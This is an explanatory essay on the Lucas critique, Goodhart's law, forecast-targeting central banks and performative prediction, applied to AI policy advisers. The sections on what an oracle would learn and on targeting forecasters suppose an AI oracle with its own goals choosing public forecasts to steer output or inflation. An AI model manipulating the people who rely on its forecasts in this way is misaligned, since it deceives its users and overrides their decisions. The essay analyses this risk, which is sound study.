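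The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. In letters from 1981, Lucas told Stanley Fischer that a "mountain of evidence" showed the problem mattered in practice, and Fischer replied that this evidence consisted of "examples, not empirical demonstrations". Fischer had a point, since Lucas's logic shows that fitted relations can move but not how far they will. Several of the model builders later tested how far they moved, and mostly found less movement than Lucas's argument had led people to expect.

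### An AI adviser as a new regime

An AI adviser learns from a world in which nobody yet followed its advice. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI each spring whether to offer an investment tax credit. In the AI's training data, investment jumped whenever a credit arrived unexpectedly, so it recommends one when investment looks weak. This may work as predicted the first time. But if the ministry regularly follows the advice, firms learn that weak investment brings a credit. They start to hold back purchases when they see weakness coming, so the advice helps cause the weak investment it was meant to fix. Lucas's formula, with his figures for a credit that is off for five years and on for one, implies that waiting for the credit reduces the capital firms want by more than half the amount a permanent credit would add.

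Even a goal-free adviser could make this mistake, because no records from before the ministry adopted it show how firms behave when they expect the ministry to follow its advice. In Lucas's terms, adopting the AI as a standing guide changes λ.

Machine-learning researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender who charges higher interest to people whom a model rates as likely to default, which makes them even more likely to default. Loan records from before the lender used the model don't contain that effect. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine an AI that can predict every course of events except those that include the response to its own deployment. They expect the problem to grow with capability, because the more effectively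 a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason people have to change that behaviour. This fits with Muth's exception for inside information, though Trivedi and colleagues argue for it without measuring it.

Lucas's criticism already covered more sophisticated models that track how the economy changes over time, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) ran a modern version of the test by training neural networks on data from simulated economies, then changing the policy rule or adding extreme shocks. Under conditions like those in training, the networks' typical error was at most 0.08 standard deviations, but under the extreme shocks it reached 3 to 4 for the most flexible networks. When a new policy rule pushed an economy outside its usual range, adding simulated data from other policy regimes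 to the training cut the error by a factor of 10 to 280. When the new rule kept the economy within that range, the error was already small. The simulated people all behaved as economic theory assumes, so these figures can't show how large the errors would be in a real economy.

### Where the parallel weakens

The argument doesn't apply to questions about things that don't react to predictions. An oracle can predict the melting point of an alloy, and the answer will stay the same even if people always believe the oracle. Fybish and Susnjak hold that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. This gives a rough test, but many questions involve both people and things that don't react. For example, the height of a river after heavy rain depends on physical processes alone unless engineers upstream open their dams in response to the forecast.

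Private advice is also less exposed. If one homeowner asks an oracle whether to fix her mortgage rate, nobody else learns the answer, and her decision doesn't move interest rates. But this holds only while few people ask. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, macroeconomists worried about a single central forecast, whereas a machine-learning model makes separate predictions about many individuals, whose reactions can together change the whole population. If most homeowners consulted the same oracle, banks would have good reason to study what it tends to recommend.

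Occasional advice may do little harm even when it is public. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that if a central bank departs only slightly from its usual behaviour, the public will take a long time to notice that policy has changed, and forecasts from past data remain usable in the meantime. The forecasts stop being usable once the departures form a pattern, so a ministry that consults an AI once is in a much better position than one that follows its advice every year.

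An AI adviser might also have more information about people than the models of the 1970s had. It could learn from many countries and policy changes, and so estimate something like Lucas's θ(λ). Researchers can also prompt language models to play the people affected by a new rule and observe their responses. *General Social Agents* (2025) suggests that such simulated people are less susceptible to the Lucas critique, if at all, because they are flexible. It also acknowledges that the method depends on finding relationships in behaviour that stay stable across settings. Past tax reforms may supply such relationships for the next tax reform, but they are less useful for predicting how people will behave once they know that the government follows an AI, because no earlier population has lived under that rule.

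## Can a model be built that stays valid when people act on it?

Economists who accepted Lucas's argument tried to estimate the reasons for people's spending instead of recording how much they had spent. These reasons were what people want (tastes), what firms can make from their workers and machines (technology), and what people can afford (constraints). They called these quantities "deep parameters", on the view that a new tax or interest-rate rule changes what people do but not what they like or how a machine works. A structural model is built on such parameters. To predict the effect of a new policy, an economist keeps the deep parameters the same, puts in the new rule, and recalculates what sensible people would do under it.

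### Working out behaviour afresh

Two equations are enough to show the method. Suppose a boom tends to continue into the next year, but people spend less if they expect high interest rates:

y<sub>t</sub> = a·y<sub>t−1</sub> − b·E[i<sub>t</sub>] + ε<sub>t</sub>

i<sub>t</sub> = g·y<sub>t</sub>

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, i is the interest rate in percentage points above normal, E[i] is the rate people expect, and ε is a random shock. The second equation is the central bank's rule, so g measures how strongly the bank responds to a boom.

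Let a be 0.9 and b be 0.5, and suppose the bank has used g = 0.5 for decades. People know the rule, so they expect an interest rate of half the output they expect. Putting that into the first equation gives

expected y<sub>t</sub> = a/(1 + bg) × y<sub>t−1</sub> = 0.72 × y<sub>t−1</sub>.

After a 1% boom, output is therefore 0.72% above normal the next year, on average. An economist who fits a line to past output will find a slope of 0.72 and forecast well with it.

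Then the bank announces that it will respond four times as strongly, with g = 2. The fitted line still predicts 0.72 for the next year and 0.52 for the year after. The structural economist recalculates the slope as 0.9/(1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.45 and correctly predicts 0.45 and then 0.20. People expect the bank to fight the boom harder, so they spend less before it acts.

### Different parameters, same past

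The structural economist needs to know a and b, but decades of records from the old regime show only that g was 0.5 and the slope was 0.72. Many pairs of a and b are consistent with those numbers.

| a | b | Slope under the old rule | Slope under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 1.08 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all three rows fit the past equally well. To choose between them, the economist has to add an identifying assumption, such as a value for b taken from theory. In 1980, Christopher Sims complained that the large economic models of the time depended on many such assumptions that nobody had good reason to believe, which he called "incredible". He preferred vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables and need far fewer assumptions. But fitting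 one here would only give the slope of 0.72.

In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue that neither Sims's method nor models of individual choice resolved the Lucas critique. They also think Lucas overstated the difficulty by treating the parameters as impossible to identify, when economists could have worked harder to identify them. The example partly supports them. If the bank had changed its rule once before, the records would contain two slopes, 0.72 and 0.45, and only a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 would fit both. But this works only if a and b stayed the same when the rule changed.

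### Do deep parameters stay the same?

In *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on his blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner argued that even a demand curve for a single good depends on conditions in the wider economy. In another post on the blog, he wrote that models of individual choice are strictly valid only in equilibrium, so they can't predict how an economy moves from one equilibrium to another. He concluded that Lucas's criticism applies to every model, including those designed to answer it.

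Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested this in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, using American data from 1966 to 1997. The Federal Reserve changed how it operated in October 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker. If Lucas was right, equations that predict inflation and output from their own past should have shifted around then, while forward-looking equations, which economists derive from people's choices and expectations, should have held steady.

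Estrella and Fuhrer found the opposite. If the backward-looking model's parameters had stayed the same, a shift as large as the one they measured would arise by chance about 35% of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model, the probability was about one in a hundred trillion. Allowing that model's random shocks to persist for several quarters raised it only to 0.15%.

The forward-looking model also fitted badly from the start. Its predictions of inflation tended to be high when actual inflation was low, with a correlation of −0.75 before the change and −0.90 after it, compared with 0.80 and 0.93 for the backward-looking model. In the simplest version, the average level of inflation and output shifted, but the estimated responses were too imprecise to show whether they had shifted too. So the test counts more against these particular models than against the idea of a structural model.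 But it shows that deriving a parameter from a theory of choice doesn't make it stable.

The backward-looking model also failed a stability test. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming one, they found a shift around 1983 that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. They recommended testing every model for stability before using it to choose a policy, and warned that even a model that passes may fail under an untried policy.

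### Why tests found so little instability

By the mid-1990s, most economists accepted Lucas's argument, but few had tested it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited his paper and found virtually no evidence that the problem mattered in practice. They also reported many studies that used a test of "superexogeneity" and seemed to refute his argument. In this test, an economist confirms that policy changed, then checks whether an equation for people's behaviour changed with it. If the equation did not change, people were apparently not adjusting as Lucas had predicted. Ericsson and Irons illustrated the test with the amount of money people in Britain chose to hold.

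*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the published studies, reached a similar result. Some studies supported the critique, but that support disappeared once the review discounted models with questionable specifications.

A failure to find instability could mean that people's behaviour barely changed or that the test was too weak to show the change. To investigate, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule, so Lucas's problem was certain to exist. He ran each economy for 30 years under an estimate of the Federal Reserve's early rule and for another 30 under an estimate of its later one. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the results and applied the Chow test, which checks whether fitting the two periods separately explains the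 data much better than a single fit. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

The test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the forward-looking economies, where the true relations had changed, it typically found a break 6% of the time, and at most 15.8%. Someone relying on it would nearly always have concluded that the relations were stable.

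Rudebusch's explanation was that the relations had moved only slightly. In a simpler version of his model with very forward-looking people, he raised the bank's response to inflation from 1.1 to 2.5 and doubled its response to output. The share of a boom that carried over to the next period fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, mainly because spending responded weakly to interest rates. The slope in the two-equation model likewise falls only from 0.86 to 0.75 if b is 0.1 instead of 0.5. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the sensitivity of spending to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to about 45%.

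Whether these movements are small depends on what the model is for. In one of Rudebusch's economies, the coefficients that carry past inflation into the future added up to 0.90 under one early rule and 0.73 under the later rule paired with it. If output stays the same, the first figure implies that a one-off burst of inflation has a total effect of 1/(1 − 0.90), or ten times the burst, while the second implies less than four times. Rudebusch traced shocks through the whole model, including output and interest rates, and found only small differences. But someone who used the inflation equation alone would reach quite different recommendations from the two fits.

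### The case that the tests were too weak

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also simulated an economy but reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, policy had large effects on behaviour, but the superexogeneity test could not detect them in small samples. Rudebusch objected that this kind of model reproduces the movements of the real economy poorly, and that its policy rules controlled the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the period.

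Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a different reason for the tests to fail. Two of the early rules Rudebusch used raised interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. His method needed a stable economy, so he increased those responses to 1.1 points. Lubik and Surico kept a weak early response because they thought it was an important part of what had changed.

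With a weak response, a rise in expected inflation reduces the real cost of borrowing. People then spend more, which can produce the inflation they expected. As with the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, several different expectations can each come true. Lubik and Surico show how much this matters with another pair of equations:

x<sub>t</sub> = a·E[x<sub>t+1</sub>] + b·E[y<sub>t+1</sub>] + shock

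y<sub>t</sub> = c·x<sub>t</sub> + shock

Here x is an economic variable and y is now the policy. Suppose a and b are both 0.5. When c is between 0 and 1, the only stable solution is for x to equal its own shock, regardless of its past values. Changing c from 0.2 to 0.9 does not change how x behaves, even though people think only about the future. But if c rises to 1.5, many solutions become possible, and in all of them 80% of each period's x carries over into the next. Years of perfect stability under moderate policies would not reveal that this change was possible.

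In a fuller model, Lubik and Surico simulated a shift from the weak early response to a strong later one, with samples of 82 and 61 quarters to match the American data. The standard test detected the shift at most 10% of the time. The test assumes that the random errors in the fitted equations have the same variance in both periods, but in the simulations the new policy cut it by more than half. Correcting for this raised the detection rate about fivefold, though it remained unsatisfactory for the output equation. Lubik and Surico also applied the correction to real American data and found that Lucas's criticism did matter for the change of the early 1980s.

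The correction made much less difference when both rules kept inflation under control, so the two sets of simulations are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Fitted relations may change little when a central bank becomes somewhat stricter, but a lot when it stops expectations from becoming self-fulfilling. Rudebusch warned that a model that had survived past policy changes might still fail under rules unlike those of the past, and a government that regularly consulted an AI would be following such a rule.

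### People who don't use a model

Lucas's argument assumes that people work out what a new policy implies. Hendry (2000) argues in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* that sensible people wouldn't try, because wars, financial changes and other events can suddenly shift the average growth of an economy, and nobody knows all of them in advance. After such a shift, a forecaster with a good causal model may go on predicting a return to the old average. Someone who expects growth to stay at its latest rate will make one bad forecast and then recover.

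Hendry cites a study of forecasts at Norway's central bank. The bank's economic model did best when forecasting a full three years ahead. When the researchers split the same period into single years and made a new forecast for each, a simple rule such as "same growth as last time" did best more often than any other method.

People who use such a rule will change their forecasts when new data arrive, but they won't change the rule when policy changes. In the two-equation model with the central bank, suppose people always expect last year's interest rate. Output then follows

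y<sub>t</sub> = 0.9·y<sub>t−1</sub> − 0.5·i<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>,

whatever value of g the bank chooses. An economist could estimate both numbers from the past, provided the bank sometimes departed from its rule, and then use them to predict the effects of any new rule. For people like these, a backward-looking equation is already structural.

Hendry's own simulations give less reason to trust the tests. He generated 120 observations of two variables and, halfway through, reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that linked them to their past values. The averages stayed the same, and standard tests detected the break less than 25% of the time. A model fitted to the whole period predicted some effects of a policy with the wrong sign. Hendry recommended keeping separate models for forecasting and for policy, because a useful policy model can forecast badly after an unrelated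 shock, and a good forecasting rule may contain no information about a policy's effects.

His defence of backward-looking models is weaker if people have access to a very good oracle. They use simple rules because they can't forecast any better, and the oracle would give them better forecasts. If people then expected the interest rate the oracle predicted instead of last year's rate, the equation above would no longer hold.

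### Predicting policy effects without the full model

Economists can avoid part of the problem by asking about smaller changes. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call a policy change "modest" if it is too small to alter people's behaviour detectably. If the central bank sets its rate a quarter of a point above its rule in one year, and it has often strayed from the rule by that much before, people will probably go on expecting g = 0.5, and the fitted slope of 0.72 will stay usable.

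Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proved in 2023 that economists can predict the effects of a large and lasting change of rule without knowing the deep parameters if three conditions hold. People must respond only to the policy they expect, not to the rule that produces it. Their responses must be proportional, so that an announcement twice as large has twice the effect. And economists must have measured how the economy responds when the authorities announce in advance a departure from the old rule.

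The two-equation model meets the first two conditions. Suppose the old records include years when the bank announced beforehand that it would set the rate one point above its rule. Output in those years was 0.4 lower than usual. The interest rate was only 0.8 higher, because the rule itself lowered the rate a little when output fell. After a 1% boom, the old rule normally gives output of 0.72 and a rate of 0.36. An announced departure of size v changes these to

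output = 0.72 − 0.4v, rate = 0.36 + 0.8v.

The new rule requires the rate to be twice output, which happens when v = 0.675. Output is then 0.45 and the rate 0.90. This matches the structural economist's answer but doesn't require estimating a or b.

In a more realistic model, people look several years ahead, so economists would need to measure responses to announcements about each of those years. Announcements that allow a clean measurement are rare, because central banks usually announce changes in response to something else in the economy. The first condition can also fail, as in Lucas's example of the Phillips curve, where a seller judges what a price rise means partly by how erratic prices in general have become because of policy, so the rule affects her directly.

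### What happens when machines learn the relations

Modern machine learning can fit far more complicated relations than the models Lucas criticised, but a closer fit to the past doesn't show which row of the earlier table is true. Xu's tests show how much the resulting errors depend on the policy. Xu simulates economies with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, the standard modern form of structural model. These can be solved again under any policy rule, so the correct answer is always available.

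The table shows the errors of one type of network, a transformer, after a change of policy. Xu trained it either on data from the old policy alone or on the same amount of data drawn from many policies and sizes of shock. The errors are in standard deviations of the ordinary training data.

| Change of policy | Trained on the old policy | Trained on many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
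| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, in a 230-variable model of the euro area and the United States | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first three policies push the economy outside its usual range, for example by increasing the number of firms, while a stricter central bank mostly does not. In the largest model, the wider training made the transformer worse, apparently because the network was too small to learn so many situations.

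These results don't show that the network worked out how people would respond to an unfamiliar policy. The test policies lay within the range covered by the wider training data, and Xu acknowledges that the study doesn't separate the value of economic theory from the value of more varied data. The network learned the right responses because the structural model had already calculated them. If that model is wrong about real people, the network will learn its mistakes. Faust (2005) argued in *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?* that all the models available for monetary policy fell far short of the ideal and that economists could not correct this in the medium term.

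Machine learning did better in a comparison that used data from real families. From 1997 to 1999, the Mexican programme Progresa ran a randomised experiment in poor rural communities, paying families who met conditions such as sending their children to school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had built a structural model of how families choose between school and other activities. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) compared the model's predictions of school attendance with those of five common learning algorithms.

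For predictions one period ahead, all five algorithms had a smaller average error than the structural model. Across eight groups of children, the algorithms' largest error was 6.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the structural model. The structural model did better in long simulations of families' lives, where its errors stayed within 10 points while those of some algorithms reached 30. The algorithms had to predict future income and pregnancies from little information, and each mistake affected later predictions. The structural model limited such mistakes by restricting the choices a family could make.

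Chen concluded that the policy did very little to undermine the predictive models. How far this answers Lucas's critique depends on whether the algorithms were trained on data from families who were already receiving payments. If they were, the data already reflected the new policy, and the task was closer to ordinary forecasting. The programme also differs from an oracle in that families were responding to a change in how much they gained by sending a child to school, not to a prediction of what they would do.

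### What an oracle would have to learn

An oracle could have a perfect structural model of the economy and still give a wrong answer if the model left out the oracle itself. The two-equation model gives an example in the first year of the new rule, after a 1% boom. People follow Hendry's simple rule and expect last year's interest rate of 0.5 again. Output will be 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and an oracle with this information will privately predict 0.65.

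Now suppose it publishes a forecast p, and everyone believes it. They know that the bank will set the rate at twice output, so they expect a rate of 2p, and output becomes

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 2p = 0.9 − p.

Publishing 0.65 therefore reduces output to 0.25. The only forecast that comes true is 0.45. As with the traffic forecast for the bridge, the correct figure would change if fewer people believed the oracle, even if their tastes, their constraints and the bank's rule stayed the same.

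To stay accurate under a new policy, the oracle would have to know what people want and can do, how they form expectations without it, and how those expectations change once they can consult it. It could learn a lot about what people want and can do from past policy changes, but not how much they will trust it, because no one had consulted it yet. The bank may also change its rule if it starts to rely on the oracle.

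An oracle that had learned all this would know f, so it could calculate the effect of each possible answer. It would need this knowledge both to make accurate public forecasts and to steer the economy. A goal-free oracle would use it only to find an answer that comes true. But an oracle that preferred low output could use it to see that publishing 0.65 leads to 0.25, while publishing 0.45 leads to 0.45.

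## What happens when decision makers steer by the forecast itself?

A central bank that doesn't trust its structural model might instead respond to whatever has best predicted inflation in the past. Officials at the US Federal Reserve proposed something similar in the late 1980s. Governor Wayne Angell wanted commodity prices to guide the growth of the money supply, and Vice Chairman Manuel Johnson also wanted to watch exchange rates and the gaps between interest rates. Economists responded by testing how well these indicators had forecast inflation. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, argued that such tests could not show which indicators a central bank should use.

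### A useful indicator can look useless

Woodford's first example has one equation:

inflation = s + u + ε.

Here inflation is measured as its deviation from target, s is an indicator the bank can see, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and ε is a shock nobody can forecast. To keep inflation as steady as possible, the bank should set u = −s, which cancels s. Inflation then equals ε and has no relation to s.

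Suppose s has variance 4 and ε has variance 1. The table shows what an economist would find in the records under different policies.

| Bank's policy | Resulting inflation | Variance of inflation | Share explained by the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the indicator | s + ε | 5 | 80% |
| u = −0.5s | 0.5s + ε | 2 | 50% |
| u = −s | ε | 1 | 0% |
| u = −1.5s | −0.5s + ε | 2 | 50% |

When the bank uses the indicator perfectly, the indicator explains none of the variation in inflation. An economist who saw only those records might advise the bank to stop watching it. If the bank did so, the variance of inflation would return to 5. In the last row, the bank overreacts to the indicator, so high readings come before low inflation.

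An oracle's record can look worthless for the same reason if the bank acts on all its warnings. But a bad record isn't evidence of good advice, because an indicator unrelated to inflation would also explain 0%. To tell a useful oracle from a useless one, someone has to know how the bank responded and what would have happened if it hadn't.

One possible reply is that if an indicator has no forecasting power, the bank already responds to it correctly and should carry on as before. Woodford thought this reply was of little use because the Fed might not know its current rule, and the best response to the first indicator might change if the Fed began to use a second.

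### Watching causes or watching expectations

Financial indicators were appealing partly because they reflect traders' expectations and so move before consumer prices do. Woodford thought that reflecting expectations made them worse guides for a central bank. Expectations show inflationary pressure only if people notice it and think the bank will let inflation happen, whereas an indicator of inflation's causes, such as output above its sustainable level, shows the pressure whether or not anyone expects the bank to act.

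He illustrated a further danger with a deliberately absurd policy. Yields on Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt, had helped to predict inflation. If the Fed raised its own interest rate whenever those yields were high, the increase would push the yields up further, and the policy would then require another increase.

Woodford also compared the two kinds of indicator in a small model of an economy with unpredictable shifts in the demand for money. While the money supply is constant, output and the gap between one-period and two-period interest rates always move together, so they predict inflation equally well. They differ once the bank responds to them. If people expect inflation to jump and then gradually fade, the one-period rate rises above the two-period rate, and a bank that responds strongly to this gap creates the money that produces the inflation they expected.

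With the values Woodford used in his illustration, expectations can become self-fulfilling once the bank expands the money supply by more than 4% for each percentage point of the gap. His formula implies that any weaker response removes at most 40% of the swings in prices. Responding to output instead has no such limit. Cutting the money supply by 10% for each percentage point of extra output removes about 87% of the swings without making expectations self-fulfilling.

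The historical evidence is less clear-cut. Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, noted in his 2004 speech *What policymakers can learn from asset prices* that the ten-year interest rate had fallen below the three-month rate before every American recession since 1964, with only one false alarm. Traders' expectations strongly affect the gap between these rates, and the Fed had been watching it, yet it still predicted recessions. This doesn't refute Woodford, because an indicator keeps some of its predictive power if the central bank responds to it only partly, as in the second row of the table. Bernanke also warned that simple forecasting relationships like this one are usually unstable.

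In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) cite evidence for Woodford's side from a study of five countries with inflation targets, including Britain and Canada. The study found that long-term inflation expectations in these countries had stopped following actual inflation. Central banks want this because it means people trust the target. But those expectations then contain little information about inflationary pressure, and Morris and Shin argue that a bank that successfully shapes people's beliefs will increasingly see "merely its own reflection" in the market.

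### Targeting the forecasters

If the best indicator is whatever predicts inflation best, a central bank might simply respond to published inflation forecasts. Suppose the bank can't observe s, but a private forecaster can. The forecaster publishes f, and the bank responds by setting u = −λf, where λ measures the strength of its response. A forecaster who wants to be accurate will allow for this:

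f = s − λf, so f = s/(1 + λ).

For any fixed λ, this is a fixed point of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani described, so a correct public forecast exists. But if the bank chooses λ to cancel s completely, it needs λf = s. Since s = (1 + λ)f, this would require λ = 1 + λ, which no number satisfies.

Suppose s is 2. If the bank ignores the forecast, the forecaster announces 2. The bank then starts to cut inflation by one point for each point of the forecast, so the correct forecast falls to 1. Seeing that forecasts are now only half of s, the bank doubles its response, and the correct forecast falls to 0.67. The bank strengthens its response again, and the correct forecast falls to 0.5. The process never settles. If the bank succeeded completely, the correct forecast would always be zero, and the bank would have nothing to respond to.

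In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) extended the argument to an economy where prices adjust slowly and shocks affect both supply and demand. Under strict targeting of private forecasts, a central bank adjusts policy until those forecasts equal its inflation target. Typically, no rational expectations equilibrium exists under such a policy, so the bank and the forecasters can't both be acting correctly on what they know. Looser rules based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, where several sets of expectations can each come true. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model.

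Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, objected that their analysis assumes all forecasters have the one true model. If they did, a central bank could hire one of them. In practice, forecasters disagree and nobody has all the information, so Woolsey thought the bank should set policy so that its own forecast hits the target, but adjust somewhat for private forecasts.

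In the simple model, private forecasts also have a larger role if the bank can commit to a fixed response. With λ = 3, the forecast is a quarter of s, and the variance of inflation is 4/16 + 1 = 1.25. If the bank instead measured s directly, with an error variance of 1, the lowest variance of inflation it could achieve would be 1.8. So an accurate private forecast can be a better guide than a poor measurement of the causes, provided the bank resists the temptation to respond more strongly.

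A stronger response brings the variance closer to 1 but gives the forecaster more influence. With λ = 99, a forecast that is 0.1 too high lowers inflation by 9.9 points. Woodford noted that such a policy gives the forecaster "extreme power over the economy" and relies on it being irrational for the forecaster to use that power. That assumption is reasonable if the forecaster cares only about accuracy, since the false forecast would miss by 10 points. But an oracle that wanted low inflation might accept the miss. It is therefore more important for an oracle to be goal-free when its users respond strongly to small changes in its answers.

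The bank could avoid the problem by asking the forecaster what inflation would be if the bank did nothing. The answer would be s, and the bank could cancel it exactly. But the bank's response would then make the forecast hard to check, which is also a difficulty for schemes that score a separate forecast for each possible decision.

### Forecasters who aren't sure how the bank will react

So far the forecaster has known λ. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that a forecaster who is unsure of the response should deliberately publish a biased forecast, even if the only aim is to minimise average squared error.

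Suppose s is 2 again, and the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut inflation by twice the forecast. A forecast of 1 is right on average, because inflation will be either 2 or 0. Leaving aside the unpredictable shock, its average squared error is 1. A forecast of 0.8 leads to inflation of either 2 or 0.4, which averages 1.2, so the forecast is too low, but its average squared error is only 0.8. The error is smaller because the bank reacts less to a lower forecast, which makes inflation less uncertain. A forecaster who chooses 0.8 to reduce the error is choosing the forecast partly for its effect on inflation.

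Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu applied this idea to the Fed staff's inflation forecasts, which the Fed's policy committee uses when setting interest rates. They compared forecasts made a year ahead with actual inflation over successive ten-year periods. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, inflation was about one percentage point higher on average when the forecast was one point higher. By the mid-2000s, inflation tended to be lower when the forecast was higher, and the last part of the data, which ends in 2016, showed no clear relation.

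A bank that had learned to cancel whatever its staff foresaw would produce this pattern, but so would staff whose forecasts had become worse. The staff also assume a path for interest rates, so their figures aren't pure predictions of what will happen after the committee reacts. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu therefore offer feedback as one of several possible explanations. The model shows that biased forecasts are not necessarily irrational when they affect policy, although earlier economists had often treated bias as a sign of irrationality.

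### Supervisors who watch market prices

Bank supervisors face a similar problem when they use market prices to decide which banks need help. Some economists have proposed making banks regularly issue a type of debt, partly so that supervisors can watch its price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies what happens when traders know a supervisor is using prices this way.

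Suppose traders know what a bank's shares would be worth if the supervisor left it alone. Rescuing the bank would add $10 to that value, but it is costly for the supervisor, who wants to do it only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $50. If the shares would be worth $45 without a rescue, traders expect one and pay $55. If they would be worth $55 without a rescue, traders expect none and also pay $55. A supervisor who sees only the price therefore can't tell whether the bank is weak or healthy.

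No consistent policy based on the price alone solves this. If the supervisor always intervened at $55, the healthy bank's shares would be worth $65. If he never did, the weak bank's shares would be worth $45. In either case the two banks' prices would differ, so he could tell them apart and would want to rescue only the weak one. Traders would expect that, and both prices would return to $55.

The supervisor can solve this problem if he has information of his own. The market narrows the answer to two values $10 apart, and his own inspection can decide between them if its estimate is never wrong by more than $5. If the estimate can be further off, the model has no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading for some banks. If it is only just accurate enough, there are also equilibria in which he intervenes too often. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices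 are most useful to an authority that already has good information.

This is close to Bernanke and Woodford's advice to central banks, but it depends on the intervention being corrective. Suppose the supervisor instead forces weak banks to sell their assets quickly to repay depositors, which makes their shares worth less. Weak banks' share prices then fall even lower while healthy banks' prices stay high, so he can learn everything he needs to know from the price. A signal is harder to read when people expect the response to offset the problem it indicates.

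Birchler and Facchinetti (2007), in *Self-Destroying Prophecies*, likewise found that using market prices to prevent trouble may destroy the information those prices contain. According to Bond and colleagues, Birchler and Facchinetti also showed that the problem remains when an authority can choose how far to intervene, as long as any intervention has a fixed cost.

As remedies, Bond and colleagues suggest that the supervisor publish his own information, follow the prices of several securities, or watch a prediction market in contracts that pay out if he intervenes. In the example, such a contract would be valuable for the weak bank and worthless for the healthy one, even though their share prices were the same.

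### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. He had in mind a link between the amount of money in Britain and incomes and interest rates. It had seemed to offer the authorities a way to control the money supply, but it broke down in the early 1970s.

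Many economists still favoured targets for money growth because they thought money was easier to control than inflation and reliably connected to it. Woodford (2007), in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, explains why most central banks gave up these targets. They could closely control a narrow measure of money, such as the monetary base, but its link to total spending varied a good deal. Broader measures were somewhat more reliably linked to spending but harder to control. Woodford attributes the unstable links to rapid financial innovation. Some of that innovation might have happened without any targets, so the failure of money targets only partly supports Goodhart's law.

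Morris and Shin describe a more direct effect of the Fed's own policy. In October 1979 the Fed began to put more emphasis on the growth of the money stock, a figure it already published every week. Over the next three years, the variance of the change in the three-month Treasury bill rate during the 90 minutes around each announcement was more than thirty times larger than before. Traders had come to care about the figure largely because the Fed was watching it.

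Goodhart's law is broader than the Lucas critique but explains less. Lucas's explanation, that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, applies even when nobody is trying to control a particular statistic. Goodhart's law warns about any regularity that an authority uses for control, whatever causes it to fail. For example, it could fail because savers move money into accounts that the official measure doesn't count, without changing their view of future policy. In Woodford's first table, the relation between the indicator and inflation disappears even though nobody outside the central bank behaves differently. That fits Goodhart's law, but it isn't the change in people's decision rules that Lucas described.

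### What central banks assume about their own reactions

Several central banks now steer by their own forecasts. Under "inflation-forecast targeting", a bank adjusts its interest rate until its projection meets a published criterion, such as 2% inflation in two years, and then publishes the projection. This avoids the problem of the private forecaster, because the bank's own staff try to measure the causes of inflation. But Woodford (2007) notes in *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* that it depends heavily on structural models. The bank must also make assumptions about its own future interest rates, and central banks have done this in different ways.

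| Interest rates assumed in the forecast | Central banks that used this method | Assumption about the bank's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the chosen level | Bank of England until August 2004 | It will not respond to the inflation it forecasts |
| The path that financial markets expect | Bank of England from August 2004; Sweden's Riksbank until early 2007 | It will do what traders expect |
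| The bank's own planned path | Norway's central bank from 2005; the Riksbank from 2007 | It will respond as it currently intends |

A forecast that assumes a constant interest rate can be evidence that the rate will change. In February 2004 the Bank of England justified a 4% rate with a projection that, if the rate stayed there, inflation would reach the 2% target after two years and then continue to rise. Woodford points out that if the economy developed as expected, the Bank would therefore have a reason to raise the rate within a year.

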